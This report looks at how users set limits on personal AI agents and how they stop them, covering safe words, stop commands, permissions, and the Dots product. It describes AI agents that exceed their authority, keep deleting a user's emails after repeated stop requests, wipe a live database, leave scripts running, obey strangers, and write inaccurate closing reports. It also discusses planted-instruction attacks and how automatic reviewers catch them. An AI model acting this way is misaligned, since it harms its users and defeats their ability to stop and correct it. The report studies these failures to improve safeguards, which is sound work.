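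In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under everyday pressures, such as a vague request or an official procedure with many steps (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). In a separate comparison of 91 pairs, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

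A successful trial run gives only limited assurance that an agent will stay within its authority. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and harness. In 24.3% of cases, the agent exceeded its authority at least once in the three attempts.

The 19.2% figure is the rate at which agents broke unstated boundaries. The researchers deliberately kept out of the tasks any text that would reveal which action was off limits, so the agents had to work it out. The figure doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, because the tasks derive from known failures. It may also miss some violations, since the judge looked only for actions the researchers had listed in advance. The study is good evidence that users shouldn't expect an agent to infer their limits, but it didn't test how much a written rule would help.

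Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have prevented some violations, or the agents may have asked more often on tasks where they were already less likely to go wrong. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, the first question came after the first forbidden action. A harness can ensure that the question comes before the action by sending the approval request itself.

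### Can people state their limits in advance?

Preset boundaries assume that users know their limits and can put them into words. Daniel can choose a spending cap without imagining every possible purchase. Limits on personal information are harder to state because they depend on who is asking, how much detail the answer gives and who it is about.

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied these limits with 169 people in the United States. For each of 60 sensitive situations, such as someone telling a friend about another friend's recent trauma, they wrote nine versions of the message that varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person discussed. Each participant imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person discussed, and marked each version as acceptable or not. The researchers told half the participants that the sender's AI assistant would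 share the message automatically.

The study produced 1,650 sets of nine answers, and 72% of the sets accepted some versions and rejected others. In those sets, a rule that simply allowed or banned the topic would have been wrong for some versions. When the same person judged two different situations, 64% of the answers matched on average. Coin flips would match 50% of the time, so a person's answers in one situation were a poor guide to their answers in another. When two people judged the same situation from the same position, 59% of the answers matched.

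Participants were also less willing to accept names and other identifying details when an AI shared them, though not less willing to accept detail in general. Among recipients of messages about someone else, acceptance of the fully identifying versions fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. So an agent can't safely copy what its user has shared in person.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for routine tasks, because Guo and colleagues chose situations that break common privacy norms. Participants also judged imaginary messages. But they could say yes or no to a specific message, which suggests that approval requests may work where general rules don't. The study didn't compare the two, though Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which people struggled to write privacy rules, partly because they knew little about the risks.

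### Learning limits or setting them by default

Users may not have to state every limit, because the agent can learn some and the provider can set defaults for the rest. An early system tried to fill the gaps with social norms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, first surveyed 70 people and found them less willing to hand over conversations in intimate relationships than in social or professional ones. They then built an "AI delegate" from several cooperating models. One model assessed the situation. A second decided what to disclose, first applying any rules the user had written and then taking into account the user's personality and common norms. A third released only the private information that this decision allowed, and a fourth wrote the reply.

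In 50 simulated conversations where the other side wanted information, a language model rated the delegate's privacy protection at 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.20 for a single model. It rated the delegate's replies slightly less appropriate to the context, at 4.73 against 4.80. Fifty people who read three such conversations rated the delegate's replies more appropriate, at 4.11 against 3.35. But the users were invented and the judges were outsiders, so these results can't show that norms predict what a particular user would want. Every check in the system also depended on a model's judgment.

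A user's profile looks like an unpromising basis for setting boundaries. In Guo and colleagues' study, neither age nor attitudes toward AI reliably predicted how much disclosure a person would accept. People with a strong need for privacy were more cautious about identifying details but no less accepting overall. Guo and colleagues warn against letting an AI rely only on a profile or past sharing to decide what to disclose.

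Learning from approval requests is safer, and GAAP does a simple version of it. It records that Daniel let one hotel have his phone number, but doesn't extend that permission to other hotels. A system that did would interrupt him less, but it would sometimes be wrong, and he couldn't take back a disclosure.

Defaults are hard to choose because people vary here too. Two participants judging the same situation agreed on only 59% of answers. An unwanted disclosure may harm someone permanently, while an unnecessary question only interrupts the user, so it makes sense to set cautious defaults and let users relax them.

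Guo and colleagues' results suggest one such default, which is to leave names out and ask before including one. They estimated that participants would accept about 72% of messages about other people that identified nobody, but only 15% to 25% of those that identified the person directly, depending on the participant's need for privacy. This default would match most of these answers, though the agent would still send some anonymous messages that people would reject.

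The people an agent talks about can't set limits on what it says about them. Carol can decide what her agent reveals about her travel plans, but Bob may object if it explains why he missed last week's meeting. Guo and colleagues argue that users should not have sole authority over such disclosures, but they don't say how an agent should settle the conflict. For now, the provider's default is the only limit that can protect Bob if Carol doesn't think of him.

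## Safe words and stop commands

Nobody can write a boundary for every situation, so a user sometimes has to stop an agent partway through a task. Bai and colleagues suggest "safe words" for this. The term comes from sexual practice, particularly bondage and sadomasochism, where partners may act out a scene in which one of them resists. "No" and "stop" can be part of the scene, so the partners choose a different word beforehand, often an out-of-place one such as "pineapple". The scene ends when either of them says it. Some people also use "yellow" to slow down and "red" to stop.

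Role-playing games have a similar problem, because a player who shouts "Let me go!" may be speaking as a captured character. In some live-action games, "cut" stops the scene and "brake" means the other players should ease off. Some tabletop groups use the X-Card. Any player can touch it, without explaining why, to make the group drop what is happening in the story.

A safe word is a word that people agree on beforehand, are unlikely to say by accident, and can use without giving a reason. It takes effect at once. How unusual the word has to be depends on where the agent is listening. When Daniel types "stop" to his agent, he almost certainly means it as a command. Carol's stand-in attends meetings where people say "let's stop there", so it needs a rarer word.

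Between people, a safe word works because the other person recognizes it and chooses to honor it. If Carol only tells the model about her safe word, she similarly depends on the model to recognize and follow it. Software can remove that dependence by detecting the word and acting on it directly.

### Similar controls

Several other controls look like a safe word but do a different job.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
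|---|---|---|
| Safe word | Halts the agent until the user restarts it | Finished actions stay as they are |
| Pause | Holds the agent, which later continues the same task | The plan the user objected to may still be in force |
| Takeover | Lets the user carry out the next steps, such as typing a password | The agent may resume afterward |
| Withdrawal of access | Shuts the agent out of an account or card | The agent can keep working elsewhere |
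| Undo | Reverses a finished action, where possible | The agent may do the same thing again |
| Family code word | Helps relatives check who is calling | It doesn't stop anything |

Bai and colleagues' safe words would "pause actions of the stand-in", so the stand-in might resume afterward. Withdrawing an agent's access is a useful backup when a stop command fails. For example, if Daniel's agent keeps paying for things after he tells it to stop, he can freeze his card through the bank.

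The family code word is the easiest to confuse with a safe word because people also agree on it in advance. It is meant to expose a caller imitating a relative's voice, so it has to stay secret. A safe word works better if everyone entitled to use it knows it. Carol shouldn't use the same word for both, because saying it in a meeting would reveal it to everyone there.

### A stop in the agent loop

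Suppose Daniel sees that his agent is about to accept the wrong dates, and he types "Please don't send that." If the harness treats this as an ordinary message, it goes through the agent loop:

1. The message reaches the harness while the model is writing or a tool is running.
2. The harness holds the message until the current step ends, or in some designs until the whole task ends.
3. The harness adds the message to the context.
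4. The model reads the context and either stops requesting tools or carries on.

An in-band stop is a stop command sent as a message that the model must read and obey. It can arrive too late, or the model can misread it, for example by taking "that" in "don't send that" to mean a different email. As with any other text in the context, the model can also give it too little weight, or the harness can drop it when condensing the conversation.

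With an out-of-band stop, the harness halts the agent even if the model would misinterpret or ignore a stop command. It discards the reply in progress, refuses further tool requests and ends the running tools it controls.

Users can't always tell whether the program will handle a stop request itself or pass it to the model, because both kinds may go through the same chat box. In OpenClaw, sending "/stop" as a whole message triggers an out-of-band stop. A message that isn't on the program's list of stop phrases goes to the model like any other text, so a detailed, polite request to stop can be less effective than a single word from the list.

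### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). By her account, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without asking.

A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Wang and colleagues report that she ended the process there, after the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

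OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database, also reports that hundreds of emails were lost. The deletions may have been reversible, although Wang and colleagues call them irreversible. One of the agent's commands mentioned moving messages to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Yue says her inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait, which led to the deletions. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, she called it a "rookie mistake". But the instruction had worked before, and she had no obvious sign that it had disappeared.

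The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it kept going after three requests to stop. OpenClaw may not have recognized them as stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a later change to the program, shows that the earlier code recognized only "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and only when one of them was the entire message. If Yue's version used that list, the single word "stop" would probably have worked, but none of her three messages matched, and the harness would have treated them all as ordinary text. They may have waited in a queue, or the model may have read them and continued anyway.

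The change added 14 phrases, including two of Yue's, and made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message. OpenClaw (2026) then added her remaining phrase and stop words in other languages in a test release with a version number dated 24 February.

| Whole message | Earlier code | After the first change | 24 February test release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Halts | Halts | Halts |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Goes to the model | Halts | Halts |
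| "Stop don't do anything" | Goes to the model | Halts | Halts |
| "Do not do that" | Goes to the model | Goes to the model | Halts |
| "Stop deleting my email" | Goes to the model | Goes to the model | Goes to the model |

Neither document mentions Yue, but the added phrases match her wording so closely that her case was very likely the reason for them.

The last row shows the limit of this approach. A frightened user may name the thing that has to stop, and no list can include every such sentence. But if OpenClaw halted at any message containing "stop", it would also halt when Daniel wrote "Find a hotel near the bus stop". As a compromise, the harness could hold all deletions, payments and outgoing messages whenever the user writes during a task, until the model has read the new message. A harmless remark would then delay these actions by a few seconds, though the model could still misread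 a real objection.

Changing the list also creates a risk. OpenClaw's *Chat commands and stopping*, a later help page, adds "halt" but no longer lists "wait". Dropping "wait" makes some sense, because people often write it when they only want a moment to think. But a user who relied on it would discover the change while trying to stop the agent. The list has to stay stable, or the software has to announce changes prominently.

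GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes a feature closer to a true safe word. Users of that agent can choose their own stop phrases. The default is "STOP", and repeating it also works, which suits someone who is panicking. The feature is on unless the user disables it.

### What keeps running after a stop

Even a stop command that works may end only part of what the agent has started. In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the current task, clears the follow-up messages waiting in that conversation and stops any sub-agents (helper agents) that the task started. A program can also request a stop for one particular task, which stops that task's sub-agents too but lets unrelated work and queues continue, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

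Scheduled jobs and background programs are harder to stop because they can run without the model. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment with OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and servers. A researcher asked one agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and monitor whether it went stale. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Halting the model at that point would have left both scripts running.

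Independent agents can also restart each other's work. The researchers told two agents to reply whenever the other posted a message, and the exchange lasted about an hour. One agent had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. If Daniel halted his agent in a similar exchange, the other agent could keep writing to it, and any scheduled job might wake it to reply.

A stop also does not recall actions that have already left the system. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would prevent the next dispatch, but somebody still had to call back the technicians already on the road. Similarly, a bank may process a payment request after the harness has stopped waiting for an answer.

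Switching the program off may be less final than using its stop command. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sub-agents interrupted by a restart can resume once the system has confirmed the original user's authority, whereas an explicit stop is permanent. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) presents the resumption of interrupted tasks as a reliability improvement. It is one after a power cut, but someone who shut the program down because the agent was deleting emails might see some of the work resume on restart.

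Different commands stop different things. All Things How, a help site, warns that "/stop" ends the agent's current session, while a separate command shuts down the Gateway, the program that connects the agent to its chat channels. After any halt, the harness should show the user which jobs are still active and which actions have an unknown result. Otherwise, the user may assume that everything has stopped because the chat is quiet.

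### How many actions finish first

A person needs time to notice a problem and reach the control. If that takes T seconds and the agent completes an action every d seconds, the number of actions that finish before the stop is about

N = T / d.

With a delay of T = 20 seconds and d = 2 seconds per action, the agent finishes about 10 actions before it stops. If Daniel is away from his screen for an hour, it finishes 1,800. Yue's first and third stop messages were about two minutes apart, which is enough time for 60 actions at this rate. Some actions can also do far more damage than others, since a single command can delete one email or a whole folder.

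An in-band stop takes longer because the message has to wait for the model. If a tool runs for another 30 seconds before the model reads anything, T becomes 50. The harness can offset the delay by holding risky actions before it carries them out. With a hold of h seconds, and assuming the agent keeps requesting actions at the same rate, the number that take effect falls to about

N = (T − h) / d,

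or zero if h is longer than T. In the original example, a 10-second hold reduces the number from 10 to five, and a 20-second hold reduces it to about zero. The hold only helps if the stop also cancels the waiting actions.

The nine-second database deletion in Wang and colleagues' collection left far less time to react. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was doing a routine task in a test environment for the company PocketOS. It used an access token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting service. The token was issued for managing domain names but could also delete live systems. After the deletion, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given".

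Even a developer watching every command would have had only nine seconds to understand the deletion and stop it. A token restricted to domain names would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had noticed it.

### When the wrong person or text triggers the stop

A harness that halts the agent at a stop word also has to check where the word came from. Suppose the hotel emails Daniel, "Please stop at reception when you arrive," and his agent reads the email through a tool. The harness should look for stop commands only in the channels Daniel uses to give instructions, not in tool results. Otherwise, anyone could halt the agent by putting the right word in an email or on a web page. OpenClaw's whole-message rule adds some protection, because a stop word quoted inside a longer message won't match.

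How much an agent stops doing should depend on who asked it to stop. A counterpart may say "stop" as a genuine request. In the United States, people reply "STOP" to a text message to unsubscribe from further messages. If the hotel clerk sends that reply to Daniel's agent, the agent should stop texting the clerk, but it need not stop searching for a flight.

A designer could add a spoken safe word to Bai and colleagues' later prototype, which works from a live transcript of the meeting, by having the harness check each piece of text before the model receives it. When the harness found the word, it would have to stop any speech already playing and discard any reply being prepared. It should also ignore the stand-in's own speech, since the stand-in might say the word while reading from Carol's notes.

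Speech recognition can miss the safe word or detect it when nobody said it. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour of continuous talk contains about 9,000 words. If the software mistook one word in 10,000 for the safe word, the stand-in would fall silent by mistake about once an hour. A distinctive two-word phrase should reduce that rate. If the software caught the real word 95% of the time, it would miss one attempt in 20. Saying the word twice would cut the miss rate to one in 400 if the errors were independent, but a strong accent or a bad microphone could make both attempts fail. The stand-in should therefore confirm aloud that it has stopped, so people know to try another control if they hear nothing.

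A stranger could use the safe word to halt Daniel's agent just before an auction closes. Keeping the word secret offers little protection once someone has said it in front of others, so the harness should also check the sender's account. OpenClaw has such a check. According to All Things How, the Gateway drops commands from senders who aren't on an approved list. But the same rule could lock Daniel out if he used a borrowed phone to stop his agent. Voice recognition wouldn't be a reliable alternative, since a synthetic voice could imitate his.

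Even a genuine stop can come at a bad moment. If Daniel halts his agent after it has canceled his old booking but before it has made the new one, he has no room. The harness should still stop the agent immediately, because the next step may be the one he wants to prevent. It should then notify him that the old booking is gone and let him decide whether to continue. A better-designed task would book the new room before canceling the old one, so that he would have a room no matter when he stopped the agent.

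### Who may halt the agent

Bai and colleagues suggest letting attendees control an overzealous stand-in, but they don't specify what an attendee could do. This control would help most if the stand-in started to reveal something personal while Carol was asleep, because otherwise nobody in the room could stop it.

But if the group is dividing up the laboratory benches, Alice could halt the stand-in just before it asked for the bench she wanted. She doesn't have to give a reason for using a safe word, so Carol might never learn whether Alice had a good one.

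The model is a poor judge of whose commands to follow. Shapira and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to interact with their agents and try to break them. The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful, including some that didn't benefit the owner. They were also vulnerable to identity spoofing. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, so they didn't estimate how often these failures would occur in normal use. They also gave the agents unusually broad access and went against OpenClaw's advice not to open an agent to several users. Still, many representatives will have to deal with people other than their owner, and an agent that obeys a stranger's request to stop may also obey the stranger's other requests.

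The harness can separate the right to halt from the right to give instructions. Stopping an agent requires less trust than directing it, because a stop doesn't authorize any new action. For Carol and Daniel, the permissions might look like this:

| Person | What they can halt | Can they restart it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Everything the agent is doing | Yes |
| A colleague the user has named as a backup | Everything the agent is doing | No |
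| Someone in the meeting | What the stand-in says in that meeting | No |
| A counterpart who receives messages | Further messages to that person | No |
| Anyone else | Nothing | No |

If Alice halted the stand-in under these rules, the harness would notify Carol, record who stopped it and keep any undelivered remarks for Carol to review. The group could leave decisions that affect Carol open until she replied. Alice would then gain much less by silencing the stand-in. But in an auction or a negotiation with a deadline, the delay itself can cause harm, so Daniel may want to let only himself and a trusted backup halt the agent.

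Users can also stop an agent by mistake. Shapira and colleagues describe an owner who thought two agents were stuck in an endless exchange, panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. A rule that lets people stop an agent without a reason is easier to accept if an unnecessary stop does little harm. The harness should therefore save the agent's work when the agent halts, so that the user can resume after a false alarm.

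### A safe word in a role-playing test

If the harness doesn't act on a safe word, the user has to rely on the model to do so. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a wider study of whether models keep to their assigned roles. One role was Lord Malachar, a villain in a fantasy game. The instructions told the model to stay in character at all times, but also to ease off or pause the scene if the player said "lantern" or gave another safety signal, such as asking to stop, expressing discomfort or saying they were under 18.

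For each model tested, a language model played the user in 240 conversations of up to eight turns, and another model judged whether each reply followed the rules. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B overrode the player's safety signals in 58% of conversations, and Google's Gemma4-31B-it did so in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often made the opposite mistake, breaking character in 73% of conversations. Breaking character is the better mistake for someone who wants the scene to stop. Haiku's lapses were concentrated where players used out-of-game controls or stepped outside the story.

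These figures don't measure how often a model would ignore a safe word in practice. They combine results for "lantern" with those for every other safety signal, and the testing was designed to return to scenarios that had already produced failures. The tests also used role-play, in which the model played a villain and couldn't delete emails or spend money.

The test is still relevant to stand-ins because the instruction to stop conflicted with the instruction to stay in character. A designer could create the same conflict by telling a model, "You are Carol, and you never leave this role." Code that checked for "lantern" and paused the scene without involving the model would avoid the conflict for that word, but a player's statement that they felt uncomfortable would still need interpretation.

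### Agents that stop themselves

An agent can also stop before anyone notices a problem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling models to quit risky tasks made them safer. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a building, but the request is ambiguous, so the agent could let in the wrong person. If the agent is able to quit, it stops and asks for clarification.

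The researchers tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details, and the simulator was designed to make mistakes likely. Each model attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting, the second let the agent quit if it wanted to, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

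Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Merely offering the option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The explicit rules raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, but the effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, with quit rules | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, with quit rules | Tasks quit under the rules |
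|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, partly because the tasks were so difficult. The 12 models averaged only 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness at the start, so their scores had little room to fall. An agent that quit so often on routine tasks would be much more annoying. The models are old by current standards, and newer ones may need less prompting or respond to it differently.

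Quitting avoids the delay in the timing calculation because the agent can stop before its first harmful action. But it works only when the model recognizes the risk. An agent that has lost the instruction to ask first, as Yue's had, may not identify a reason to quit, and it could lose the quit rule in the same way.

Shapira and colleagues found that an agent's judgment about when to end a task can be uneven. When a researcher asked an agent to check for changed files until nothing was changing, it waited about three minutes and sensibly ended the task. The same agent left two scripts running with no end condition. When asked what would happen if it did this for ten files, it correctly warned that the processes would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but it left the existing ones running.

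The harness can set a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgment or the user's attention. It could halt Daniel's agent after 50 actions unless he extends the task. At one action every two seconds, the agent could run unattended for no more than 100 seconds. That would be too short for some jobs, and 50 actions could still do a lot of damage.

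## Controls in the personal agents now on sale

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots and Meta launched Muse, personal agents that work through their users' accounts. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among Dots' tasks, so a dot could do roughly what Daniel's agent does. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that each dot has its own computer, keeps working between conversations and starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Muse soon drew a complaint that it had read private messages without permission.

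Dots also look for work that nobody has assigned. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Asking for approval just before the first step that affects the store is sensible. But the user never asked for a refund, so the dot has no instruction from which to work out its limits. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested exceeded their authority in about a fifth of runs even when they had an instruction. Standing rules and permissions therefore matter more for an agent that finds its own tasks.

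OpenAI used to advise against giving an agent this much freedom. Its help page for an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, tells users to avoid open-ended prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." A dot with a general goal and access to a mailbox has nearly the same assignment.

### Permissions for connected apps

An agent reaches a user's mailbox or calendar through a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for these connections. It covers ChatGPT in general and doesn't mention dots, so a dot may have further rules. The table applies the settings to a mailbox.

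| Setting | Reading an email | Sending an email or making another change |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | Goes ahead if low-risk, otherwise may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, if the app supports it |

"Allow read actions" would suit Daniel's hotel task because the agent could search for the booking without interrupting him but would have to ask before writing to the hotel. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it lets an agent read a calendar freely but requires approval for an invitation. "Allow all actions" is closer to the Turbo mode in Google's Antigravity, which was on when the agent erased a photographer's drive.

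With "Allow low-risk actions", Daniel no longer decides which actions need his approval. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health or financial information. An email to the hotel would therefore probably still trigger a request for approval, but he can't be sure without trying it. He may also disagree with the risk rating, since an email to accept a higher room price looks much like one to ask about parking.

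The approval request appears as a card that describes the app and the proposed action. Depending on the account, the card can have buttons to refuse, to allow the action once, to allow future low-risk actions or to allow all future supported actions. A user who presses "Always allow" to send one email won't get to review the next one before it is sent.

OpenAI limits the damage a lasting permission can do. "Always allow" isn't available for actions that need additional safety review, and members of company-managed workspaces can't use it to give a lasting permission. The standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", so a user can grant this broadest permission only to one app or account at a time. A saved approval can't override an employer's restrictions or OpenAI's own protections, and ChatGPT may refuse some sensitive actions without showing an approval card.

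If the app supports it, each connected account can have its own setting. Carol could choose "Always ask" for her work mailbox and "Allow read actions" for her personal one. She could then protect her colleagues' correspondence without writing a rule about which topics are confidential.

Tightening a permission leaves the app connected, so a user who wants to end future access has to disconnect the account. The mail service may also have its own control for unlinking it. Memory and data retention have separate settings, so after disconnecting his mailbox, Daniel should check what ChatGPT has saved to memory from it. When an employer blocks an app's direct actions, ChatGPT may still be able to retrieve information that the workspace has already synced from the app.

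### Signing in to websites

Many services have no connected app, and for those a dot can use its browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Since 2 December 2026, it has been able to sign in with passwords the user has saved. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, this takes three steps:

1. The dot asks to sign in to a particular website.
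2. The user checks the address and approves the use of a saved login.
3. The dot signs in and stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies.

OpenAI says that if the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the AI model never sees the password. That prevents the model from repeating it in an email or typing it into a fake website. But while the dot is signed in to Daniel's hotel account, it may be able to cancel his booking or use a stored card without the password.

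The approval in the second step covers the sign-in, and the dot can then use that session without asking again. If Daniel approves a login on Monday so the dot can check a price, the dot could still be signed in on Thursday when it reads a web page with planted instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against such instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Daniel can reduce it further by restricting which websites the dot may open and clearing its cookies after a sensitive task.

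The earlier ChatGPT agent instead paused and asked the user to take over the browser and type the password, and it took no screenshots while the user did so. This was less convenient, but the user was looking at the right page when the session began. The agent's cookies persisted between sessions, so its logins could also outlast their purpose.

### Rules, checks and the pause

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls on what a dot does. Users can set their own preferences in Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts. A rule can express a preference only Daniel knows about, such as never wanting a room above a bar, while the check can catch a harmful action he didn't think to forbid.

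Like any boundary on spending, a Custom Rule about money is safer when the card the agent uses has a low limit. Custom Rules are better suited to preferences that no bank can enforce, such as which clients to address formally, and mistakes there usually do less harm.

Users can also review a dot's work and change its direction. With a slide presentation, they can review most of the work by looking at the finished slides, but with a hotel booking, Daniel also needs to see the messages and payments that led to it. His sent folder and card statement are therefore still worth checking.

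OpenAI tells users that they can pause a dot at any time. As with OpenClaw's stop command, users need to know what continues afterward. They can partly test this safely by giving the dot a harmless recurring task, such as adding a line to a document every few minutes, and pausing the dot partway through. If new lines keep appearing, the pause doesn't stop scheduled work. The test can't show what happens to a payment already on its way to a bank. Pausing the dot also may not sign it out of a website, which may keep the session open until it expires.

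### How Dots differ from the agent they followed

OpenAI has withdrawn the ChatGPT agent, which had absorbed Operator, the agent that bought the eggs. The ChatGPT agent's documentation is still useful for comparison because it shows which controls OpenAI once considered appropriate for similar work.

| Control | ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | The user describes it, and can schedule repeats | The user sets goals, and the dot also suggests work |
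| Signing in | The user types the password | The user approves a saved login |
| Checks on actions | Confirmations for high-impact actions; required supervision on certain sites | A separate check, plus approvals |
| Limits | Choice of apps; employers can request blocked websites | Custom Rules, permissions and a choice of websites |
| Review | Chats, browsing history and screenshots, kept until the user deletes them | The user can follow and review the work |
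| Halting | The user can interrupt a task, and pause or delete scheduled ones | The user can pause the dot |
| Default for large organizations | Off until the workspace owner turns it on | Available unless an administrator opts out |

The clearest difference in approach is "watch mode", which required the user to watch while the ChatGPT agent worked on certain sites. An agent designed to keep working between conversations can't often depend on the user watching, so software checks have to do some of the supervising. This makes it more important to know how well those checks work.

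The default for organizations has also reversed. Enterprise customers had to turn the ChatGPT agent on, whereas dots became available to eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. Each person still has to create their own dot.

The old product also shows how a conversation log differs from an action log. Its users could look back at screenshots and browsing history. Their employers received conversations through OpenAI's Compliance API, a service that exports records for oversight, but the export left out individual actions such as use of the virtual computer and requests to apps. A company investigating Daniel's hotel change could have read his instruction and the agent's closing message, but not seen which buttons the agent had pressed. The studies of coding agents found that closing messages are often wrong.

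### What counterparts learn

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* groups the controls under built-in safeguards, access and permissions, and action review and approvals. These mainly help the dot's owner. A clerk who receives a refund request from a dot needs to know that an agent wrote it and whether the customer has approved it, but the clerk can't see the approval card on the customer's screen.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented default disclosure for 21 of 30 agents, and it remains the broadest survey of this gap. But it covers the products of 2025, before Dots and Muse existed, and the only agent it found to sign its web requests, the ChatGPT agent, is no longer available. The count is therefore better evidence that disclosure was uncommon across the industry than of what any current agent does.

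Users can set up disclosure themselves. Daniel could add a Custom Rule telling his dot to begin each email to a business with "I'm an AI agent writing for Daniel." If he has also set his mailbox to ask before sending, he can check that the line is there. This works for a few emails a week, but for an agent that writes dozens a day, a notice that the provider adds automatically would be more reliable.

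### Automatic review inside OpenAI

OpenAI also runs agents for its own staff. In a post for developers on securing persistent agents like OpenClaw, it lists the parts of its approach: trusted software that manages the agents, sandboxing, automatic review of actions, agent identity and observability. A sandbox keeps an agent from reaching anything outside a restricted area. Agent identity generally means that the agent has its own credentials, so its actions appear separately from an employee's in a log. Amazon's Kiro outage showed the risk of running an agent without that separation. Observability means that engineers can follow what the agent is doing from its records.

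OpenAI has published figures on the automatic review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how it works in Codex, the company's coding agent:

1. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in designated folders and run local commands.
2. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, it requests permission.
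3. A second Codex agent considers the request in light of what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect. It then approves or rejects the action.
4. After a rejection, Codex receives the reason and can look for a safer method. The harness halts the run if rejections keep coming.

The reviewer is a separate agent because the first agent is trained to complete the task, which pushes it toward treating a permission request as an obstacle. A separate reviewer's policy is also easier to test and improve.

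Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, the user would have received requests for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer rarely gets in the way, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much harm it prevents. In a separate sample of actions that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. At that rate, it would reject six or seven of 720 acceptable actions, so all seven rejections in the illustration could have been false alarms. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100% on this measure, although some of the users' approvals may have been careless.

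The evidence on safety comes from artificial cases, because real traffic inside OpenAI contains few dangerous actions.

| Test | Share of cases the reviewer caught |
|---|---|
| Agent goes too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions, three main types of attack | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions, all types of attack | 90.2% |

Trębacz and colleagues judge that most of the missed attacks in the last row weren't serious. They also caution that automatic review doesn't guarantee security and needs other forms of monitoring alongside it.

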